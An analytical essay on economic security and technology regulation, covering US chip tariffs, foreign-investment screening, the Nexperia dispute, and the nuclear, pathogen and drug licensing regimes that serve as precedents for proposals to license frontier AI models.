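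The tariff is poorly matched to Commerce's finding that dependence on foreign chips is the danger. The chips that American data centres depend on are exempt, while chips bound for China are taxed in full even though they don't add to that dependence. In the first half of 2026, $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country almost untaxed, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026).

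The administration's better argument is that the tariff is only the first phase. Factories take years to build, and taxing AI servers in the meantime would slow an industry that officials also consider vital to security. The Commerce Secretary recommended broader tariffs after trade talks end, with relief for companies that invest in American production, but Trump said only that he might consider them. The day after the proclamation, Commerce announced an agreement with Taiwan that follows this approach. It includes $250 billion of direct investment and at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees, according to *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (Okun, 2026). If the investment arrives, the threat of a tariff may help American chipmaking more than the tariff itself.

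Commerce was due to update Trump on data-centre chips by 1 July so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. Nothing had appeared by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026), which cites an estimate that ending the exemption would cost $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The estimate comes from a trade association whose members include large data-centre operators, so it is probably somewhat high. In September, Lutnick said a broad tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

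The administration has been similarly careful with other tariffs. In November it proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, largely to replace the emergency-power tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February, as Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* explains. Most chips and servers are again exempt, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*.

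### "Essential commerce"

Tariffs don't stop a foreign company from buying an American factory. In the 1980s the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy 80 per cent of Fairchild, a Californian chipmaker. Opponents warned that the United States would come to depend on Japan for chips, and some observers compared the deal to "selling Mount Vernon to the Redcoats", according to the Institute for International Economics' *The Exon-Florio Amendment* (2006). Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a company with French roots, so opponents objected more to Japan's strength in the industry than to foreign ownership.

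Fujitsu dropped the deal, but Congress had noticed how little the government could have done to stop it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments chaired by the Treasury, could only study a deal and give advice. To stop one, the president had to declare a national emergency or rely on another area of law, such as antitrust.

Senator James Exon proposed to let the president block takeovers that threatened "the national security or essential commerce" of the country. The Reagan administration objected that "essential commerce" would extend the meaning of security from defence to the economy in general. *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment* (Jackson, 2013) reports that Reagan vetoed the trade bill containing the phrase partly for that reason. Congress removed the phrase and passed the Exon-Florio amendment in 1988.

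The deletion mattered less than Reagan's officials had hoped, because Congress left national security undefined. Exon told the Senate to read the term "in a broad and flexible manner". The president could consider whether foreign control would reduce American industry's ability to meet defence needs. He needed only to find credible evidence that the new owner might do something that threatened security, and to judge other laws inadequate. When companies asked the Treasury to define the term, it declined because any definition might limit the president.

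Congress has since widened the power twice. A 2007 law added critical infrastructure. Reviews were still limited to deals that gave a foreigner control until the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended them to smaller stakes that come with a board seat or access to private technical information. The rules on smaller stakes cover companies involved in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Critical technologies include those that Commerce lists as emerging or foundational, so because Commerce was slow to list them, investment screening also had gaps.

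In January 2026 Trump ordered HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to sell a chip business that it had bought from Emcore twenty months earlier for about $2.9 million. The business makes chips from indium phosphide, a material used in the lasers that send data through optical fibre, including between machines in a data centre. The Treasury said that HieFo might gain access to Emcore's know-how and might divert the supply of chips away from the United States. The first concern is familiar from export control, and the second is very close to what Exon meant by essential commerce.

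Governments can also block investors from allied countries on national security grounds, as President Biden did in January 2025 when he stopped the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel. President Trump allowed the purchase in June, after the companies gave the US government a "golden share" with a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad.

A company has few ways to fight such an order, because Congress exempted the president's decision from judicial review. In 2014, the D.C. Circuit ruled that a Chinese-owned company, which President Obama had ordered to sell its wind farm projects in Oregon, had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence. But courts still can't review whether the projects threatened national security.

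### Japan, the European Union and China

In 2010, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan fell sharply for about two months after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands. China denied that it had imposed a ban. Japan depended on China for roughly 90 per cent of its supply of these metals, which are used in powerful magnets for motors and electronics.

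Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 does not define economic security, but its full title describes economic measures as a means of ensuring national security. The government can designate a product for support only if people's lives or the economy rely on it, Japan depends or may come to depend too heavily on foreign sources, and outside action could interrupt the supply. The first list had 11 products, including semiconductors, magnets, fertiliser and antibiotics. Companies that make them can apply for subsidies. The Act also lets officials examine important equipment before power companies, banks and other essential services install it, but requires officials to limit restrictions to what is reasonably necessary.

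The EU published its first economic security strategy in June 2023. It lists four risks: fragile supply chains, attacks on infrastructure, technology leaks, and foreign governments using economic dependence for coercion. A revision in December 2025 set priorities that include inward investment, critical technologies and sensitive data. Neither document creates legal powers, but in the revision the EU promised to use its existing trade and investment powers earlier and with more coordination.

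A separate EU law on economic coercion applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU adopted it in 2023, after China blocked Lithuanian goods in a dispute over Taiwan. Officials must identify a particular foreign act and its purpose, which is much more specific than finding that the economy has been weakened.

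China goes furthest in the other direction. President Xi Jinping announced a "holistic" concept of national security in 2014, and the 2015 National Security Law defines it to include the state's power to govern, the people's welfare and sustainable economic development. Because this definition already covers the economy, officials do not need a chain of reasoning like the one in Section 232 to treat economic policy as a security matter.

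In April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. Within weeks Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant for lack of magnets. In October China announced that foreign manufacturers would also need its permission to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. It planned to review applications case by case when the rare earths were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military applications. This rule closely resembles American controls on foreign goods made with American technology.

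### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took the power to block or reverse the company's decisions for up to a year. He said he feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. He used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had invoked before. It lets the government keep essential goods available in an emergency, whoever owns the company. A Dutch court separately suspended the chief executive over how he had run the business.

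The Dutch were also under American pressure. Wingtech was on the Entity List, and the day before Karremans acted, Commerce had extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. Court papers show that American officials had told the Dutch months earlier that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

China responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which finished about 70 per cent of its chips. Honda cut production in North America, and European carmakers warned that they might have to do the same. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after China had begun to allow exports for civilian use. His concern about supply was plausible, but his intervention caused the shortage he was trying to prevent, because the Dutch government could control the company's headquarters but not most of its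 production.

### Kitchen cabinets and magnets

Critics say that economic security can justify restricting almost anything. Nearly every product affects jobs or investment somewhere, so nearly every import can weaken the economy a little. In October 2025 Trump used Section 232 to put a 25 per cent tariff on kitchen cabinets, which Reinsch says do not "pass the laugh test". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that governments use national security to rationalise protectionism. Reinsch expects Section 232 tariffs to be the hardest of Trump's tariffs to defeat in court, because the statute is broad and judges do not like to second-guess a president about threats. The definition sets no limit, so if courts do not set one either, only the president's own restraint limits the use of these tariffs.

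Countries do use supply as a weapon, and did so long before the modern statutes. A witness told the Senate Finance Committee in the 1980s that Francis Drake had crippled the Spanish fleet by burning its barrels, and that the English navy later came to depend on Scandinavian tar and rope. The events of 2025 are better evidence. In November, as part of a truce with Trump, China agreed to suspend its October rare-earth rules in return for the United States suspending the Entity List extension that had covered Nexperia, each for a year. American officials had adopted that extension on national security grounds, but suspended it to keep magnets arriving.

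This evidence is convincing, but it supports a narrower ground than the one in Section 232. Magnets come mainly from one country, whose government has shown that it will withhold them, and buyers cannot quickly find other suppliers. Kitchen cabinets come from many countries, and households can wait for them. Japan's test would distinguish magnets from cabinets, but a test based on lost jobs does not.

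Even real dependence on imports does not always justify a tariff. Reinsch notes that for aircraft, medicines and minerals, Trump found a threat but did not impose tariffs immediately, which would have raised costs for the American manufacturers he wanted to strengthen. Tariffs on advanced chips from Taiwan raise the same problem. The main danger to supply is a Chinese blockade of the island, not a decision by Taiwan to stop selling, and a tariff helps only if it gets factories built elsewhere.

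### The American lead in AI

Economic security can justify keeping advanced chips and models from foreigners, if the technology would give a rival economic and military strength. It can also justify opposing any rule that slows American developers, if the country's own strength depends on staying ahead. The two policies are hard to combine. Trump's January 2025 order on AI made it national policy to maintain American dominance in order to promote economic competitiveness and national security, among other aims. He relied on similar reasoning in December 2025 when he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

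The strength of the second argument depends on what a rule would delay. A 30-day government review before release would delay a company's sales by a month but very little of its research, because it can train its next model while officials test the last one. The review would therefore take much less than a month off the six-month lead over China that Hassabis estimated. A limit on training would stop the work that produces the lead, so it would reduce the lead much more unless China accepted the same limit. People who argue that regulation helps China often leave out this difference.

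Restrictions on foreign access can also damage the lead. Since July 2025 the administration has run a programme to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, with faster export licences and government credit. Applications were due on 30 June 2026, during the dispute over Fable. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the government's willingness to cut off foreign users from the best models showed that the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant" to its decisions, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation and security. For a bank in Toronto that had built its software on Fable, the shutdown was the kind of supply risk that Japan and the EU now plan against.

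The two policies also differ in what officials have to prove. To restrict foreign access, officials need a statute and usually a finding that someone can at least ask to see, but they can leave a technology unregulated without making any finding. They can reject a safety rule on the grounds that the country would lose its lead, without estimating how large the lead is or how long the rule would delay anyone.

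## Licences for nuclear plants and dangerous pathogens

Nobody may run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds that it is safe enough, and laboratories must register before they acquire the most dangerous pathogens. Officials can leave most other technologies unregulated without making any finding. Congress based the reactor and pathogen rules on national security and public health together, and several proposals for licensing frontier AI models borrow from them.

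### The double test

In 1946 the U.S. Congress gave the government a monopoly on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. It let private companies into the industry in 1954, although the new Atomic Energy Act still made defence and security the "paramount objective" of atomic policy. Under *42 USC 2133*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must refuse a commercial licence if it thinks the licence would be "inimical" to either "the common defense and security" or the health and safety of the public.

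The security half of the test covers less than its wording suggests. In the 1960s a Florida man argued that a planned plant near Miami should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The commission at the time refused to consider enemy attack, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 1968. According to the opinion on Justia, Congress had been concerned with guarding nuclear material, keeping foreigners from controlling plants, protecting secret data and having enough material for defence. The Act also bars foreign owners, though Congress relaxed that rule in 2024 for companies from most allied countries. Because these security questions are fairly specific, most licensing work concerns the other half of the test, health and safety.

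### Two stages

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the two approvals a company traditionally needed, a construction permit and an operating licence. The company first submits a safety report covering the plant's design, site and possible accidents. NRC staff check the report against the regulations and assess the environmental effects, and an independent committee of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives its own opinion. After a public hearing, the company can get a construction permit. It must then file a final safety report and go through another review to get an operating licence. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence covering both stages, but they still can't operate the plant until the NRC has verified that it passed the required inspections and tests.

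Labour unions once challenged this sequence, arguing that the commission would find it very hard to refuse an operating licence after a company had spent heavily on a plant near Detroit. The U.S. Supreme Court answered in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961) that the company was building at its own risk and that the commission would have to make a positive finding of safety before the reactor ran. The commission licensed the plant. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted, although nobody was hurt.

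### A minimum that ignores cost

The NRC must find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety before licensing it. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, notes that neither Congress, the NRC nor the courts have ever defined the phrase concretely. In practice the NRC presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it complies with the regulations.

The courts have been clearer about what the commission may not consider. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that most "backfits", changes it orders to plants it has already licensed, had to be worth their cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, sued, and in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) the D.C. Circuit read the Act as having two tiers. The first is adequate protection, which the commission must define and enforce without regard to cost. The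 second is any safety beyond that minimum. The commission may choose whether to require it, and may compare costs with benefits when deciding.

Suppose the NRC is considering requiring a second emergency generator at nuclear plants. If it decides that the public would not be adequately protected without one, every plant must install it, even if the expense would force the plant to close. If the plants are already adequately safe, the NRC can decide that the generator costs too much. The court struck down the 1985 rule because it could have let the NRC weigh costs when deciding what counted as adequate protection. The NRC issued a clearer rule in 1988, which survived a second lawsuit.

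The judges did not demand zero risk. They also quoted with approval a 1973 decision in which the commission's predecessor reasoned that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". Applied to AI, that principle would stop officials from calling a model safe because the country needs to stay ahead of China. But the protection is weaker than it appears, because the commission decides the minimum safety standard, and officials worried about cost can set it a little lower and give a technical reason.

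### Safety, cost and delay

No member of the public is known to have died from radiation from an American commercial nuclear plant. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) reports that someone living within a few miles of a plant receives about 0.1 millirem a year from it. The legal limit for the public is 100, and the average American gets about 620 from all sources, including medical scans. The magazine treats these figures as evidence that the rules are too strict, but they are equally good evidence that the rules work. Because every American plant has operated under these rules, we can't tell from the record which interpretation is right.

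The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, also exposed a weakness in the reviews. Safety studies had concentrated on breaks in large pipes, but the accident began with a small valve that stuck open, and operators made it worse by misreading their instruments. About half of the reactor's core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radiation.

The case against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rests on how few new reactors the United States has built. According to President Trump's May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), the country authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Trump blames the NRC for charging applicants by the hour and trying to eliminate even the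 most remote risks.

Those two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, suggest that licensing was not the main problem. The owners applied in 2008 and got their licence in 2012, but the second reactor did not start selling power until 2024. The project cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors, and companies never finished the other 12, mostly because natural gas was cheap and construction was expensive. Still, regulation costs more than the wait for a licence, because new requirements can force a company to redo work on a half-built plant. An NRC task force complained in 1985 that such changes, known as backfits, had cost consumers billions of dollars and may have made some plants less safe.

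### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Trump's order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on any new reactor, a process that had previously taken several years. Trump also told the commission to consider the benefits of nuclear power to "economic and national security" alongside safety. Congress had already written in 2024 that licensing should not unnecessarily limit those benefits. But neither Congress nor Trump removed the requirement of adequate protection, so under the 1987 ruling these benefits can justify relaxing only the second tier.

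Most of the changes so far concern procedure. In March 2026 the NRC finished a new licensing route for designs that differ from conventional water-cooled reactors. Under a rule that took effect in May, applicants can rely on general findings for up to 100 of 119 environmental issues, according to the National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026). Another rule sets deadlines for contested hearings from December. Unless the NRC first receives significant objections, another would limit the Advisory Committee mainly to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues from February 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews* (2026).

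The most disputed proposal, published in July, would end plants' duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limits. The duty has applied for about 50 years, and the NRC now wants to rely mainly on the limits. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compares the duty to telling drivers to stay under 55 miles an hour but also to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that the duty gave companies a reason to keep doses very low. The proposal would also allow some workers to receive 10,000 millirem in a year, twice the present limit, if they stayed under 25,000 over five years.

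Trump had asked the NRC to reconsider its assumption that every dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. The NRC kept the assumption because it found too little evidence for a safe threshold, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). The NRC says the existing limits already provide adequate protection, which puts the duty in the second tier, where it may consider cost. That argument is legally sound, but under the NRC's own model any increase in doses would cause some additional cancers, though too few to detect.

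It is too early to know whether faster licensing is less safe. Nieh told Reuters that the NRC would take longer than 18 months if safety required it, and he rejected a think tank's claim that the White House had compromised the agency's independence (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). Staffing is a more immediate worry. Fellow commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*).

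When Trump signed his nuclear orders, an official said that the Energy and Defense Departments would use their own powers to approve reactors on federal land for national security purposes, including reactors for AI data centres. The NRC would have no direct role, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Security is a second test that a plant must pass under the Atomic Energy Act, but here it is a reason to excuse the plant from review by the civilian safety regulator.

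The Energy Department has also approved privately funded test reactors, after its own safety reviews. Between January and late November 2026, seven new small reactor designs achieved a sustained chain reaction, five of them through the department's programmes for private developers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). These are good evidence that the department can approve an experiment quickly, but most were brief physics tests, which provide little evidence about the safety or cost of a working power station. A rule that the NRC completed in October lets companies reuse such results when they apply for a commercial licence, though the commission says it will still review each application independently.

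### The select agent list

Pathogens are much harder to control than reactors, because they can reproduce and a dangerous quantity fits in a small tube. In 1995 a white supremacist ordered plague bacteria by post, and the US Congress responded by regulating transfers of the most dangerous germs and toxins. Laboratories that already had them did not need to tell anyone. In autumn 2001 somebody sent anthrax through the post and killed five people, and the next year Congress required every laboratory holding such material to register. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove his guilt.

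The Federal Select Agent Program now covers about 60 pathogens and toxins. The Secretary of Health lists those that threaten people, after considering how much harm each one does, how easily it spreads and whether treatments or vaccines exist. The Secretary of Agriculture lists threats to animals and plants. Both must consult the public on changes and review their lists at least every two years.

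A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent applies to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. It lists the agents, the rooms and everyone who will have access. It also appoints a responsible official and writes plans for security, safety and emergencies. The FBI checks each person against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Congress barred some groups from access entirely, including people with serious criminal convictions and users of illegal drugs. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess whether its staff are trustworthy and keep monitoring them. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and the laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

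These rules depend on a laboratory knowing what it has. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army facility in Utah had for years been shipping live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories because its staff wrongly believed they had killed the spores. The rules did not cover dead spores, so many of the recipients had no reason to take the precautions that live spores require.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

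Registration controls who may hold a listed pathogen, but only a few kinds of experiment with it need separate approval. The government has mostly used research funding to control work that could make a pathogen more harmful or contagious, often called gain-of-function research. Its first policy, in 2012, followed a dispute over whether to publish two bird flu studies. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for such research on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily.

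The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health began requiring a panel to review the riskiest proposals before it would fund them. Only a handful of projects went through this review in the next few years, and critics suspected that funding officials were referring too few. A broader policy, issued in 2024 and due to take effect on 6 May 2025, covered all federal agencies that fund such research. On 5 May, Trump signed an order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy and told them to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

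Officials missed that deadline by almost 11 months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health, told Reason (2025) that there had been no practical reason for the delay. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 28 July. It sorts domestic research by its likely result:

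1. Research is dangerous if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven listed outcomes and could seriously harm society. No federal agency may fund it.
2. Research is potentially dangerous if it could lead to one of those outcomes and cause such harm. An agency may fund it only after a single national review body has considered it, normally within 90 days.

Scientists must classify their own proposals in writing, and a committee of at least five experts at their institution helps assess the risky ones. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declare harmless. If a project turns out to be dangerous, the scientists must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they don't, they and their institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

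Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new policy replaces oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with a test based on consequences. A list is easy to apply, but it leaves out anything its drafters did not foresee. The new test can cover a new pathogen, but the scientist seeking the grant is the first to decide whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of going wrong, and another careful scientist may disagree.

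The policy's larger gap is private funding. An institution that takes no federal funds is only encouraged to follow the rules, and the White House acknowledges that stopping all such research would need a new statute. The policy also exempts purely computational research, even if it uses software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The exemption ends when a proposal includes plans to create the agent. Officials will monitor AI in biology but have not banned its use in hazardous projects, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out.

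### Are chips like uranium?

That exemption makes sense as long as laboratory work remains the difficult step. Frontier AI also has a difficult step, which is training a model on a very large number of advanced chips. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare the chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science, and treat the NRC's two-stage process as one template for approving AI systems.

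The comparison between AI and nuclear technology is strongest on supply. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Large training centres also use too much electricity to hide easily. Belfield suggests that companies should first notify the government of a large training run, then submit a risk assessment and eventually perhaps need approval, with a second approval before release. Companies that refused to comply would not be allowed to accumulate the chips.

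Belfield recognises that the plan depends on the best models continuing to need enormous computing power. Physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb requires, whereas the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, as DeepSeek's V3 showed. A regulator could keep lowering its threshold, but it would then regulate more and more ordinary companies.

Somebody who steals the plans for a reactor still has to find uranium, but somebody who steals model weights needs far fewer chips than the developer used for training. Chip controls can therefore delay the next frontier model but do little about copies of existing ones. The NRC can safely leave its main licensing decision until a reactor has been built, because a reactor without fuel is harmless. A model can be dangerous as soon as training ends, because an intruder can copy it or the company can use it internally, and requiring approval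 only before release would be too late to prevent either.

The NRC can also draw on decades of experience with how reactors fail. Engineers know that a reactor must stay cool and can calculate what happens if a pump stops. AI developers have no comparable way to predict what a model will do in situations they have not tested. Three Mile Island weakens this contrast, because regulators had been licensing plants for two decades by then and had still studied the wrong kind of accident. Licensing can begin before officials understand every danger. But "adequate protection" works because the NRC can translate it into rules about pipes, pumps and concrete. An AI regulator given the same standard today would have far fewer tested rules for applying it.

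The select agent programme is a better precedent for model weights than the reactor licence. Both weights and pathogens are small, easy to copy and dangerous in the hands of an insider. A similar law could require developers to register their most capable models, vet the people with access to the weights, accept inspections and report thefts immediately. Belfield cites a 2024 RAND assessment that no AI company could reliably keep out organised cybercriminals, let alone a foreign intelligence service. The law would have to work before the first serious leak, because a thief would need only rented servers to run a stolen model, not the skill and laboratory it takes to grow a stolen pathogen.

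## Approval before sale: medicines, and the proposal to treat AI models the same way

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls products that people take home, whereas the nuclear and pathogen rules control places where people handle something dangerous. A company may not sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the agency approves it, and the company has to supply the evidence. Congress created this system on public health grounds in two steps, each after a disaster. In May 2026 a White House adviser suggested treating AI models the same way.

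### Two disasters

In 1937 American law prohibited mislabelled and adulterated drugs but did not require companies to test new drugs for safety. That summer S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee company, wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the powder in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. The mixture killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995).

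Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists went looking for the bottles, as Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981). They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Their only legal ground for seizing the drug was the label, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency could not have acted.

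A bill to replace the old law had been stuck in Congress for years. Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner, used the deaths to argue that public welfare required control over new drugs, and Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. Companies now had to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But they could start selling it if the FDA did not act within 60 days, so a drug could reach the market because a reviewer was too busy to assess it in time.

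When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey found its evidence more anecdotal than clinical and kept asking for better data. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It caused more than 10,000 such defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The company had already given thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links 17 American births with defects to the drug.

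Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices and extravagant advertising. After thalidomide, Congress passed his bill unanimously. From October 1962 a drug needed the FDA's explicit approval, and its maker had to prove with "adequate and well-controlled" studies that it worked.

A better argument for the second requirement than thalidomide is that an ineffective drug harms a patient who could have taken an effective one. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had stopped it under the old safety test. Congress also told the FDA to re-examine drugs it had approved since 1938. By 1984 the agency had ruled about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, so the problem Kefauver had started with was real.

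### From first test to withdrawal

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA its animal results and its plan for the trial. An independent ethics board must also approve the plan. The company can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Phase I trials usually involve 20 to 100 volunteers and look for safe doses and immediate side effects. Phase II trials test the drug on up to several hundred patients with the disease. Phase III trials, often with thousands of patients, compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

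The company then applies to sell the drug for a stated use. FDA staff check the data, the proposed label and the factory. The agency aims to decide within about ten months, or six for a priority drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2018). The Act requires "substantial evidence", which the FDA has traditionally taken to mean two convincing Phase III trials, though it often accepts less. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, whereas an export official needs some reason to fear a product before stopping its sale.

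Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases is therefore compatible with a drug that harms one patient in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 people harmed if ten million took it. For this reason, companies must report side effects after approval, and the FDA can order further studies, new warnings or limits on distribution.

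To withdraw an approval, the agency normally has to produce evidence against the drug and offer the company a hearing. But the Act, as reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), lets the Secretary of Health suspend sales first and hold the hearing afterwards if the Secretary finds an "imminent hazard to the public health". A secretary used that power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug. Most companies withdraw a dangerous product themselves once the agency presses them.

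### Two kinds of mistake

Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Vioxx was an extreme case. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Serious safety concerns emerged for about a third of them, usually leading to a stronger warning, but only three were withdrawn.

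Delays in approving drugs also kill people, although nobody can identify the patients who would have lived. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund extra reviewers, and the FDA has worked to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues calculated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, a result that the FDA disputed.

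Both findings can be right, because hiring more reviewers shortens the wait without making anyone less careful, while a deadline may push a reviewer to approve a doubtful drug. The Philipson estimate also depends on the new drugs being useful, which the FDA had required companies to prove. It is therefore weak support for releasing a product sooner when nobody has measured its benefits.

### Cigarettes

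In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate tobacco under its existing powers. It classified nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it, then restricted sales and advertising to minors. Tobacco was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, so the health case for regulation was very strong.

The Supreme Court rejected the rules by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that the Act allows only products that are safe for their intended use, so the FDA would have to ban cigarettes because it had found them deadly. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, all on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. She concluded that Congress could not have meant to give the FDA this power.

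O'Connor also doubted that Congress would give an agency a decision of such economic and political importance without saying so clearly. The Court later developed this idea into the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of that size. Mark and Scher conclude that, for the same reason, an approval system for AI would need a new statute, and an official could not create one by declaring a chatbot to be a drug.

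Congress responded to the ruling in 2009 by passing a separate law for tobacco. A new product needs the FDA's permission unless it is substantially equivalent to an older one, and the usual test is whether selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA must consider the whole population, including people who might start smoking because of the product and smokers who might quit. Congress also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or cutting their nicotine to zero, and let products already on the market in February 2007 remain. The most harmful products could therefore still be sold, while makers of possibly safer new ones had to apply for permission.

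### An "FDA for AI"

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed an FDA for algorithms in 2017, before the current models existed. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, both supported licences in testimony to the Senate. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a detailed scheme, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft.

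| Stage | New drug | Frontier model under Salvador's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to begin | FDA can object before tests on people | Regulator authorises training above a computing threshold |
| Tests | Three phases of trials | Experiments that the company and regulator plan during training |
| Standard | Substantial evidence of safety and effectiveness | A list of requirements written for that model |
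| Release | Sale with an approved label | Release under conditions set out on a "deployment card" |
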